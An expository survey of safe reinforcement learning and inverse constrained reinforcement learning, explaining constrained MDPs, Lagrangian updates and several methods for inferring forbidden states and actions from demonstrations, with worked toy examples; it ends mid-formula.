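# Learning safe behaviour in reinforcement learning from demonstrations of permitted and forbidden actions

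## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must pursue the reward while avoiding certain states or actions, such as collisions or excessive motor torque. Engineers usually specify these restrictions by hand. They can instead supply demonstrations, which are recordings of acceptable behaviour, unacceptable behaviour or both, and the agent learns from them what to avoid.

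A robot that must reach a target without hitting obstacles can be trained with a reward for arriving and a penalty for each collision, but the penalty is hard to set. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a low penalty can lead to reckless movement and a high one can discourage exploration. Suppose that a dash straight to the target earns 10 points and causes three collisions on average, while a detour earns 7.3 and causes none. With a penalty of 0.5 per collision, the dash nets 8.5, so the robot learns to dash despite the collisions. With a penalty of 5, the dash nets −5 and the detour still nets 7.3, but early in training the robot has not found the detour. It has only moved and hit things, so standing still, which earns 0, is the best option it knows. Testing penalties is also laborious, because the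 designer must train a policy for each one.

### Reward, cost and limit

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (where the robot and the obstacles are), takes an action $a$ (a motor command) and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The next state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the total reward over one run of the task, called an episode. Most authors discount the return by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

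A constrained Markov decision process, the framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, takes the collisions out of the reward and counts them separately as a cost $c(s,a)$. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most $\varepsilon$. The designer only has to decide how many collisions are tolerable, and no longer has to guess how many points to deduct for each one.

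The limit $\varepsilon$ also separates hard from soft constraints in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A constraint is hard when $\varepsilon$ equals the lowest cost any run can have, usually zero, and soft when $\varepsilon$ is larger. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out violations, and only the detour qualifies. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and no discounting, the robot may dash in one run out of three, collide three times in that run, and still comply, because it averages one collision per run. This is a weak notion of safety wherever one violation does permanent damage. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists stricter forms. Some set limits that must hold at every step, for example when exceeding a torque limit once can wreck a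 motor. Others cap the probability of failure, which the same framework covers if entering a failure state has a cost of 1.

The most common way to solve the constrained problem brings the penalty back, but lets the algorithm adjust its weight. That weight, $\lambda$, is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises return minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each round of training the algorithm applies

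$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the current policy and $\eta$ a small step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violation. Here is the rule at work on the robot, with $\varepsilon = 1$, $\eta = 0.2$, and a robot that by now knows both routes:

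| Round | $\lambda$ | Dash, net | Detour, net | Choice | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7.3 | dash | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 7.3 | dash | 3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 | dash | 3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 7.3 | detour | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 | detour | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 | dash | 3 |

From round 3 onward, the robot repeats a cycle of one dash and two detours. This averages one collision per round, exactly the limit, but none of the robot's individual policies has a cost of 1. Real training runs have a similar problem. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed that the traditional update makes cost and multiplier oscillate because it responds only to the accumulated sum of past violations, and they added terms that damp the oscillation. Under a hard constraint ($\varepsilon = 0$), the multiplier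 in the toy case can never fall. It climbs from 0 to 0.6 to 1.2, and from then on the robot always takes the detour.

A fixed penalty is the special case in which $\eta$ is zero. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that a fixed weight sets a trade-off but does not control the resulting level of violation. The robot example illustrates this. Every weight below 0.9 yields three collisions, every weight above 0.9 yields none, and at 0.9 the two routes tie. In an example from neural network training, where at least half of the network's parameters had to be zero, searching for an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs.

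Adapting the weight does not guarantee that the agent will stay within the cost limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 fixed weights on each of eight simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark and found that the best weight depended on both the task and the limit. They then compared the best fixed weight with two adaptive rules. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit on average. The fixed weight and the standard update both averaged about 25.5, and the update rule of Stooke and colleagues, tested in a single configuration, averaged 30.8.

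### Four kinds of example

All of this assumes that someone can write down the cost function. When no one can, the learner has to rely on examples instead, and how much it can learn from them depends on what kind of examples they are.

Suppose first that every demonstration shows only permitted behaviour. Every recorded state is then acceptable, but other states may or may not be, and a rule that permits everything fits the data perfectly. To identify what is forbidden, the learner needs an assumption about why the demonstrator avoided the other states. The usual assumption is that an expert who passes up a more rewarding route does so because that route is forbidden.

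Forbidden demonstrations alone have the opposite problem, because a rule that forbids everything fits them. They also show no acceptable way to do the task, but they can be easy to get. Pham and colleagues cite a 2017 project by Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, who deliberately crashed a drone into surrounding objects to learn which directions were safe to fly.

When the data include labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden behaviour, the boundary must pass between them, which can greatly reduce the number of possible boundaries. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted how many forbidden regions were consistent with the data in a small example. After four permitted demonstrations, 256 candidates remained. Adding forbidden trajectories reduced that to 3. The method generated these trajectories itself by assuming that any route more rewarding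 than the expert's must break the constraint, so the count measures how much forbidden examples help only if their labels are right.

The fourth kind combines a few labelled examples with a large unlabelled set. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, give the example of a handful of recordings of cars running red lights and a large archive of ordinary human driving, some of which may be just as bad. Behaviour that is much more common in the forbidden recordings than in the archive is suspect, and the archive also provides many examples of how to drive. The labelled examples can instead show permitted behaviour. In Peng and Billard's *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), expert recordings supply the permitted states and the agent's own attempts form the unlabelled set.

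Labels can also apply to either single actions or whole recordings. Pham and colleagues label single actions in particular states. An action is negative if it makes failure inevitable, even if the failure comes later, as when a vehicle accelerates after passing its minimum braking distance. It is positive if the agent can still recover afterwards, and uncertain if nobody knows. These labels are precise but laborious to produce. Labelling a whole recording takes far less work, and Burnwal and colleagues note that accidents and user reports of toxic chatbot output routinely produce such labels. However, these labels are ambiguous, because a recording of a crash may contain hundreds of harmless actions, and the learner has to work out which actions to avoid. *OSIL* (2026) addresses the same problem, with neither reward nor cost known at any step, by training a model to estimate how likely a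 piece of behaviour is to be forbidden.

A poor action is not necessarily a forbidden one. A robot that stands still all day performs badly but breaks no rule. The dash breaks a rule but performs very well, so a learner that ranked recordings by return alone would put it first. In Burnwal and colleagues' definitions, preferred and non-preferred recordings both have high returns, but only the preferred ones satisfy the constraints. The field's terms are ambiguous, because "negative", "bad" and "non-preferred" can each mean either poor or forbidden. A method built to avoid failure at the task may teach an agent little about constraints.

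### Copying an expert

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use permitted demonstrations. It uses recorded pairs of states and actions to train a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state, as one would train an image classifier. It needs no reward function and no further trials. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe an early success from 1988, when a network called ALVINN, with a single hidden layer of five units, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. They write that a cloned policy is valid as long as the learned mapping from states to actions is valid.

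Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's goal. It assumes that the demonstrations are at least roughly optimal for some unknown reward function, estimates that function, and then finds a policy that maximises it. When the behaviour involves long-range planning, the goal may be a more compact description than a list of what the expert does in each state, and the agent can pursue it in states the expert never visited. But the goal is hard to identify because, as Liu and colleagues note, various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. For example, an expert who walks around a patch of floor may find it slow to cross or may know that it is off limits. Researchers who want to learn the constraint therefore usually assume that the reward is known.

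Cloning has another weakness that directly affects safety. Each small mistake a cloned policy makes changes the state in which it must act next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how the agent drifts into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where its predictions get worse and take it further from those the expert visited. This is called covariate shift. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a low error on the recordings does not guarantee success in execution.

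How far the learner can drift depends on the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, such as motor commands, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for smooth, deterministic policies even in systems that damp small disturbances. With discrete actions, such as chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial. Recordings that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path limit the error of plain cloning, and policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in simulation. The theorems concern distance from the expert, so they bear on safety only where the drift could lead to something forbidden.

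If the expert never drives the robot within ten centimetres of an obstacle, the recordings don't show what to do at five centimetres. The cloned policy will still output an action there, but nothing in its training has connected that state with danger. More recordings of equally careful driving would not fill this gap.

### Measuring the result

Return measures how well an agent does its task, but an agent can raise its return by breaking the constraint, as the dash does, so return alone is not enough. The second measure is usually the violation rate, the share of time steps or of episodes in which the agent breaks the true constraint. These two rates can differ widely. If an agent runs for ten episodes of 100 steps each and collides once in each of five episodes, its violation rate is 0.5% by time step and 50% by episode.

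When a method produces an explicit forbidden region, intersection over union can also measure how well that region matches the true one. It divides the area that lies in both regions by the area that lies in at least one. On a floor of 100 tiles, 10 of them forbidden, a learner that marks 20 tiles, including all 10 forbidden ones, scores 10/20, or 0.5. A learner that marks only 5 tiles, all correctly, scores 5/10, also 0.5. The two scores are equal even though the first learner keeps the robot off every forbidden tile and the second leaves half of them open.

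Peng and Billard's results include a real example of the cautious case. When a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal among obstacles, one version of their method had an intersection over union of only 0.46, but the resulting policy broke the true constraint in just 0.47% of time steps. The learned region covered 94% of the forbidden space and about as much harmless space. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by reporting both the share of the safe region that the learned constraint leaves open and the share of the forbidden region that it leaves open. On the tiled floor, the cautious learner gets 89% and 0%, and the careless one gets 100% and 50%.

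## Inferring forbidden actions from permitted behaviour alone

Suppose three routes lead to the same goal in 4, 6 and 8 steps. Each step reduces the return by one point, so the returns are −4, −6 and −8. An expert who knows all three routes always takes the second, so something on the first is probably forbidden. The expert has no reason to take the third route even if it is safe, so its absence from the recordings is only weak evidence that it is forbidden.

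### Routes that would have earned more

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, turns this inference into an algorithm. The algorithm needs a known reward, a model of how the system moves, and demonstrations that are optimal or within a known margin of optimal. For each demonstration, it generates other trajectories that start and end in the same places, obey the model and earn a higher return. (The paper uses the term "lower cost", where cost is a quantity that the expert minimises, such as path length, and not a cost of breaking constraints.) By the same inference, each of these trajectories must break the unknown constraint somewhere.

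The program finds them by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one trajectory in the set of better ones, picks a random direction in which to deform it, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, every better trajectory is equally likely to come up. The program then divides the space into cells $z_i$ and gives each cell a variable $O(z_i)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. Every trajectory supplies one condition:

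$$\sum_{z_i \in \text{demonstration}} O(z_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z_i \in \text{better trajectory}} O(z_i) \ge 1 .$$

An integer program, which searches for whole-number solutions to such conditions, finds a map of forbidden cells that satisfies them all. In the three-route example, the 4-step route has three cells between start and goal. If none of them lies on the expert's route, the second condition means that at least one of the three is forbidden, which rules out only one of the eight ways to label them. The 8-step route adds no condition because it earns less than the expert's.

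Such a condition excludes a smaller share of the possible labellings as the unexplored stretch gets longer. With ten undetermined cells, it excludes one labelling in 1,024. The program therefore also alters demonstrations one point at a time. If a single new cell would have improved the route, that cell must be forbidden, which eliminates up to half of the remaining candidate maps.

The same reasoning limits what any learner can know with certainty. To prove that a state is forbidden, the learner must know that every other state on the better route is permitted, including the one just before it, so the forbidden state lies within one step of the boundary. Chou and colleagues proved that if the system moves at most $\Delta x$ per time step, every provably forbidden state lies within $\Delta x$ of the forbidden region's boundary. For continuous trajectories, only states on the boundary itself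 can be proved forbidden. If a robot moves at most 5 centimetres per step, for example, the learner cannot prove that any part of a table more than 5 centimetres below the surface is forbidden.

Even in that layer, some cells may not be provably forbidden. When the expert minimises distance, a straight demonstration gives no information about what is forbidden, because no shorter route exists. Long straight edges of an obstacle are also hard to identify, because no shorter path passes through only one of their cells.

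To fill in the rest of the map, the authors added a preference for maps in which neighbouring cells have the same label. This gives up the guarantee but worked well in simulation. The solver recovered a U-shaped forbidden region without error for a simple point robot and came close to zero error for a vehicle that steers like a car. For a robot on hilly ground, a single demonstration was enough to recover the maximum permitted slope exactly. Forbidden regions were harder to infer from people driving in a simulator, because they did not drive optimally. The authors treated any route more than 10% better than the driver's on the task objective as certainly forbidden. For smaller improvements, they steadily lowered the probability that the route was forbidden, reaching zero for routes that were barely better. This experiment had the highest map error of all. They scored every experiment by map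 error, so the results do not show what return or violation rate an agent would achieve with the map.

### Allowing for an imperfect expert

People do not take the best route every time. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the optimal expert with one who merely favours better routes. They borrowed a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues had introduced in 2008 for learning rewards. It follows the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions that fit the data, choose the one with the most randomness, because it adds the fewest assumptions. When actions have predictable results, a trajectory $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$ has probability

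$$P(\tau \mid C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids the forbidden set } C,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the expert pursues the reward. At $\beta = 0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches perfection. With $\beta = 1$, the three routes have these probabilities:

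| Forbidden | 4-step route | 6-step route | 8-step route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| The 4-step route | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| The 4-step and 8-step routes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If nothing is forbidden, ten demonstrations that all follow the 6-step route have a probability of about 5 in 10 billion. Forbidding the 4-step route raises this to 28%, and that constraint is a sensible one to infer. But forbidding the harmless 8-step route as well raises the probability to 100%. Removing any trajectory that the expert did not use makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the demonstrations more probable, so a learner that maximises likelihood alone will forbid every state and action missing from the demonstrations.

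Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. Each candidate constraint bans one state, action or feature, such as driving on a certain surface. In each round, the algorithm discards any candidate that a demonstration breaks. It then calculates the probability that a trajectory would break each remaining candidate at some point, and adds the candidate with the highest probability. In the example, it forbids the 4-step route first, with a probability of 0.867 against 0.016. It recalculates the probabilities before the next round.

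Picking constraints one by one can miss the best combination, but after $i$ rounds the chosen constraints cover at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ constraints would cover. This lower bound is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%.

The algorithm stops when the best remaining constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence by no more than a set threshold. This divergence measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the demonstrations' and, unlike the likelihood, does not depend on the number of demonstrations. For an expert who always takes the 6-step route, it equals minus the logarithm of that route's probability. It starts at 2.14, falls to 0.127 when the 4-step route is forbidden, and reaches 0 when the 8-step route is forbidden too. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore leave the 8-step route permitted, while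 the authors' choice of 0.1, which suited their tasks, would forbid it.

The expert's assumed reliability, $\beta$, matters as much as the threshold. With $\beta = 3$, forbidding the 8-step route would reduce the divergence by only 0.0025, because an expert that reliable would hardly ever take that route anyway. Anyone using this method has to choose the threshold and $\beta$, or scale the reward, without seeing the true constraint.

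The main test was a 9-by-9 grid on which agents had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found true constraints on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading right would rarely make anyway. Lowering the threshold or using fewer demonstrations produced more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely but included many false constraints.

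In a second experiment, the researchers recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Using the walkers' reward, estimated from earlier recordings on an empty floor, the algorithm inferred which one-foot squares were off limits. It placed an obstacle in the right part of the room. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, which walkers were already unlikely to cross given the other constraints, and wrongly marked three other squares as off limits. Neither experiment measured how an agent performs with the learned constraints.

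If even one demonstration enters a forbidden state, the algorithm permanently rules that state out as a candidate constraint. The method also checks every state in turn. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) applied it to a continuous system, a pendulum, by dividing its possible states into a grid, and the constraints inferred on the grid transferred well to the original system. But a pendulum has only two state variables, whereas a simulated walking robot may have over a hundred. With ten values per variable, the robot's grid would have more than $10^{100}$ cells.

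### Training a network in a loop

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, kept the probability model and replaced the list of candidates with a neural network. This constraint network, $\zeta(s,a)$, outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted) for any state and action. Training alternates between the agent and the network:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward while keeping its expected cost, calculated from $1-\zeta$, close to zero. The algorithm does this with a Lagrange multiplier.
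2. Run the policy and collect its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network so that its output rises on the expert's trajectories and falls on the agent's.
4. Return to the first step.

The adjustment follows the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

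where $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs along a trajectory. In the three-route example, the push on each route is the expert's frequency minus the agent's. At first the agent mostly takes the short route, and the pushes are −0.867, +0.883 and −0.016. Once the short route is closed, the agent splits its runs between the other two, and the pushes become +0.119 on the 6-step route and −0.119 on the 8-step route. Wherever the two behave alike, the pushes cancel.

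The remaining −0.119 is another form of the over-forbidding described earlier. Anwar and colleagues counter it with a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that favours outputs close to 1, so that the network forbids only what is necessary to explain the expert's behaviour. A fixed weight sets the strength of this term and plays a similar role to Scobee and Sastry's threshold.

Training a new policy after each update to the network would be very slow, so the authors update the network up to ten times on trajectories from the same policy. They weight each state and action by the ratio of the network's new output to its old one, which corrects for the outdated policy, and stop early if the ratios imply that the policy is too outdated. They found that both the weighting and the early stopping were important on one of the robots.

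In the first experiment, an agent was meant to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a marked tile. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth over one tile and earned more than the expert. In the other two experiments, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" earned reward for distance covered. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, and the true constraint banned them from going more than 3 units behind the origin. The expert data consisted of 1 recording for the track, 10 for the half-cheetah and 45 for the ant.

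The experiments compared the new method with two others. One trains a classifier once to separate the expert's behaviour from that of an unconstrained agent. The other adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier keeps learning to tell the agent from the expert while the agent learns to be mistaken for the expert. The new method and the adversarial one both reached the expert's level, and the classifier trained once did much worse. An agent that only has to repeat the expert's own task may therefore gain little from the new method.

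The difference appeared only when the authors moved the constraint from the ant to two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a point-shaped robot that earned reward for circling the origin. With the constraint from the full method, both new agents reached the expert's level. With the constraints from the other two methods, they committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though a violation ended that agent's episode. The classifiers from those two methods had forbidden too much, which is common when all the examples are permitted.

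### When actions have random results

The trajectory model is exact only if an action always has the same result in the same state. Otherwise, a trajectory's randomness comes from both the agent's choices and the environment's response to them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates these two sources mathematically. The ordinary principle of maximum entropy favours randomness from both, although the agent controls only its choices. Osa and colleagues explain that this amounts to a bonus for entering regions where the outcome is unpredictable.

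Suppose a robot can either take a dry corridor to one known spot or step onto ice and slide to any of ten spots with equal probability. All eleven outcomes have a return of −6, and an expert with no preference takes each option half the time. The ordinary model predicts that the robot will cross the ice in 10 runs out of 11, because ten of the eleven possible trajectories do. The expert crosses it less often than predicted and so seems to avoid it, and a learner that updates a constraint network on the difference would start to forbid the ice.

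Maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. In the example it correctly predicts half and half. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, used it to extend Scobee and Sastry's method. The probabilities come from working backwards from the end of the episode:

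$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ permitted}} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)} .$$

$Q$ is the value of an action, averaged over the possible next states $s'$, so a state gets no extra value just for having many possible successors. $V$ is the value of a state, a smoothed maximum of the values of its permitted actions.

When actions have random results, as on a slippery floor, an agent may be unable to guarantee that it will never enter a forbidden state. McPherson and colleagues therefore let each constraint set a maximum probability of entering the state on the next step. The algorithm infers this maximum from the largest risk that the expert accepted, and raises it where necessary so that every neighbouring state has a permitted action. If an expert once took a step with a 10% chance of slipping into a pit, the inferred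 maximum for the pit is at least 10%.

They tested the method on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a different, random direction. They fixed the permitted risk at 25% for all states, so the experiment did not test how well the algorithm infers an expert's tolerance for risk. From 100 demonstrations, the first five constraints the algorithm chose were true. The sixth, at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, was false, and the algorithm missed true constraints further out. Computation time grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of cells in the grid makes it about eight times as long.

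Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, carried causal entropy over to continuous states and actions. They describe behaviour by features $\phi_i$, such as the time spent in some area, and give each a weight $\lambda_i$. The learned cost is the weighted sum of the features. With no tolerance for mismatch, the weights follow the rule

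$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\phi_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\phi_i]\big)\Big).$$

This is the usual update for a Lagrange multiplier, except that the expert's average replaces the limit a designer would set. The penalty increases for anything the agent does more than the expert. For complicated constraints, a neural network learns the features along with the weights.

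In a later version of the paper, Baert and colleagues used a grid where the environment sometimes ignored the agent's action and moved it to a random neighbouring cell, and they varied how often this happened. As random moves became more frequent, their agent's return fell slightly and its violations rose slightly. Anwar and colleagues' method, which uses ordinary entropy, worked with a little randomness but failed with more. A sampler of the kind Chou and colleagues introduced recovered the constraints perfectly without randomness but became unreliable as randomness increased. Generating less ambitious trajectories reduced its violations but required more computation.

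The authors also tested five simulated robots with predictable dynamics, each of which could earn more by moving in a forbidden direction or staying in a forbidden area. The results depended heavily on the weight of entropy in the objective. A larger weight means that the learner expects a more erratic expert. The violation rate here is the share of time steps:

| Robot | Return, weight 0.00001 | Violations | Return, weight 0.0001 | Violations |
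|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,985 | 0% | 7,338 | 0% |
| Half-cheetah | 3,895 | 0% | 4,085 | 0% |
| Swimmer | 177 | 33% | 257 | 0.2% |
| Walker | 1,647 | 0% | 1,858 | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 27 | 22% | 26 | 11% |

With the better weight, three robots committed no violations and the swimmer almost none, but the pendulum still spent about a tenth of its time in forbidden states. The authors advise tuning the weight for each environment, which is awkward in practice because nobody can measure violations of an unknown constraint.

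Their method matched the earlier ones on the ant and had higher returns with fewer violations on the half-cheetah, walker and pendulum. On the swimmer it had the fewest violations, though the adversarial method had higher returns. It outperformed the others most in a simulator built from recordings of German motorway traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable. Even an expert trained on the true distance and speed limits could not avoid all violations there, because some episodes began with the car already breaking those limits. In a repeat of the transfer from the ant to the point robot and the damaged ant, their constraint did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' and far better than the rest.

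The agent starts training by pursuing reward with no knowledge of the constraint, so it will break the constraint many times before learning it. Baert and colleagues acknowledge this. Where violations do real harm, this limits the method to simulators. All the methods described so far need either a model of the system or an environment to practise in, but researchers have also developed offline variants, and Bayesian ones that track many candidate constraints at once.

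### Constraints that hold on average

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, aim to learn soft constraints, such as an average limit of 3 units of energy per run. Suppose the 4-step route uses 6 units and the 6-step route uses 2. An expert who takes the 4-step route in one run out of four averages exactly 3 units and complies. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have to classify the 4-step route as permitted, because a demonstration used it. A learner that allows for soft constraints can still assign that route a high cost and infer that the expert was limiting how often it was used.

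To learn such a cost, Gaurav and colleagues fix the limit $\varepsilon$ in advance and alternate between two problems. They first find the policy with the highest return whose expected cost under the current cost function is at most $\varepsilon$, and add it to a collection. Then they change the cost function to raise the lowest expected cost in the collection as far as possible, while keeping the expert's expected cost at or below $\varepsilon$. Eventually, every policy with a higher return than the expert's has an expected cost above $\varepsilon$. Gaurav and colleagues proved that if only one policy achieves the expert's return, the process ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert.

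The version used in the experiments lacks this guarantee. It raises the average cost of a mixture of past policies, which is easier to compute than finding the policy with the lowest cost. It also gives less weight to the agent's trajectories that resemble the expert's, since otherwise the algorithm would try to raise and lower the cost of the same behaviour at once. This reweighting improved results only slightly. Instead of a Lagrange multiplier, which oscillated in tests, this version uses a fixed penalty together with steps that move the policy back within the limit.

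They compared the learned costs with the true ones on two 7-by-7 grids and two versions of a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The new method's mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues and 0.12 to 0.31 for the adversarial method. Its agents also came closest to the expert in the states they visited and the actions they took there, but on one grid and one cart task their lead over the adversarial method was smaller than the variation between training runs. In motorway recordings, where the learned constraint covered speed and the gap to the car in front, the new method assigned high costs to fewer of the states that the expert had visited. None of these comparisons measured return or constraint violations.

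Anwar and colleagues' method did surprisingly poorly, given that it had matched the expert in their own tests. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that those tests involved only simple constraints, such as a single boundary, and that the method may need careful tuning for each new constraint. Gaurav and colleagues' own method must repeat the full cycle of policy training many times, and they expect it to take longer than either competitor. They also doubt that it would detect a poor demonstrator. If an expert took a long route out of inattention, they think the method would infer a false constraint that makes that route optimal.

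## What permitted behaviour cannot reveal

A state may be missing from an expert's recordings because it is forbidden, because the expert had no use for it, or because the sample is too small. More recordings of the same task help only in the last case.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a room from the west door to the east door. A rug covers the middle of the floor, and a storeroom opens off the north wall. In every recording the robot drives around the rug and stays out of the storeroom. The rug alone may be forbidden, or both the rug and the storeroom may be. The recordings would be identical in either case, because the storeroom is a dead end and entering it would only delay the delivery. It may also be that nothing is forbidden, and that crossing the rug gains 2 points by saving time but loses 5 points through a part of the reward that nobody wrote down.

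The explanations lead to different behaviour once the job changes. If the robot has to fetch a box from the storeroom, it can go in under a constraint on the rug alone, but not under a constraint on both the rug and the storeroom. If an urgent parcel makes the shortcut worth 10 points instead of 2, a robot that loses 5 points for crossing the rug will drive across it, while a robot with either constraint will still go around.

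### What the recordings do determine

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) worked out which cost functions fit an expert's behaviour. Their test uses the advantage of an action,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the expert throughout. A positive advantage means that the expert could have earned more. For a hard constraint, a cost function belongs to the feasible set if it is positive for every action that has a positive advantage and that the expert never takes, and zero for all other actions.

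Driving onto the rug has a positive advantage, so it gets a cost. Entering the storeroom does not, so it gets none. The recordings would also fit a cost on the storeroom, and leaving it out reflects the same preference for small constraints that guided Scobee and Sastry. The recordings don't determine the size of the rug's cost either, since a cost of 1 fits as well as a cost of 100. In two of the four test grids, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. An agent with a different task could enter those cells.

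Calculating the advantages requires knowing where each action leads and what the expert would do in each state, and the robot may have to drive somewhere to find out. Yue, Li and Liu proved that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it, so halving the error takes about four times as many tries. Their first algorithm sends the agent wherever this error bound is largest. Their second considers only policies that could still be optimal, so it explores less in states that no good policy would visit. The second algorithm needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies compared, which included random and maximum-entropy exploration, although all six eventually performed about equally well. The analysis assumes that the agent can observe the expert's choice in every state it visits, which a fixed set of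 recordings does not allow.

### Several tasks, one constraint

A recording of a robot fetching a box from the storeroom would show that the storeroom is permitted. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method based on this idea. Its example is a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method needs expert recordings of several tasks and the reward for each, and it assumes that all the tasks have the same constraint and dynamics.

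The method is a game between two players, both of them optimisation procedures. Write $J(\pi, f)$ for the expected total of $f$ over an episode under policy $\pi$. For each task $k$, the policy player finds the best policy that the current constraint $c$ allows:

$$\max_{\pi_k} \; J(\pi_k, r_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_k, c) \le 0 .$$

The constraint player then looks for one function that penalises all these policies as heavily as possible compared with the experts:

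$$\max_{c} \; \sum_k \Big[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi^E_k, c) \Big].$$

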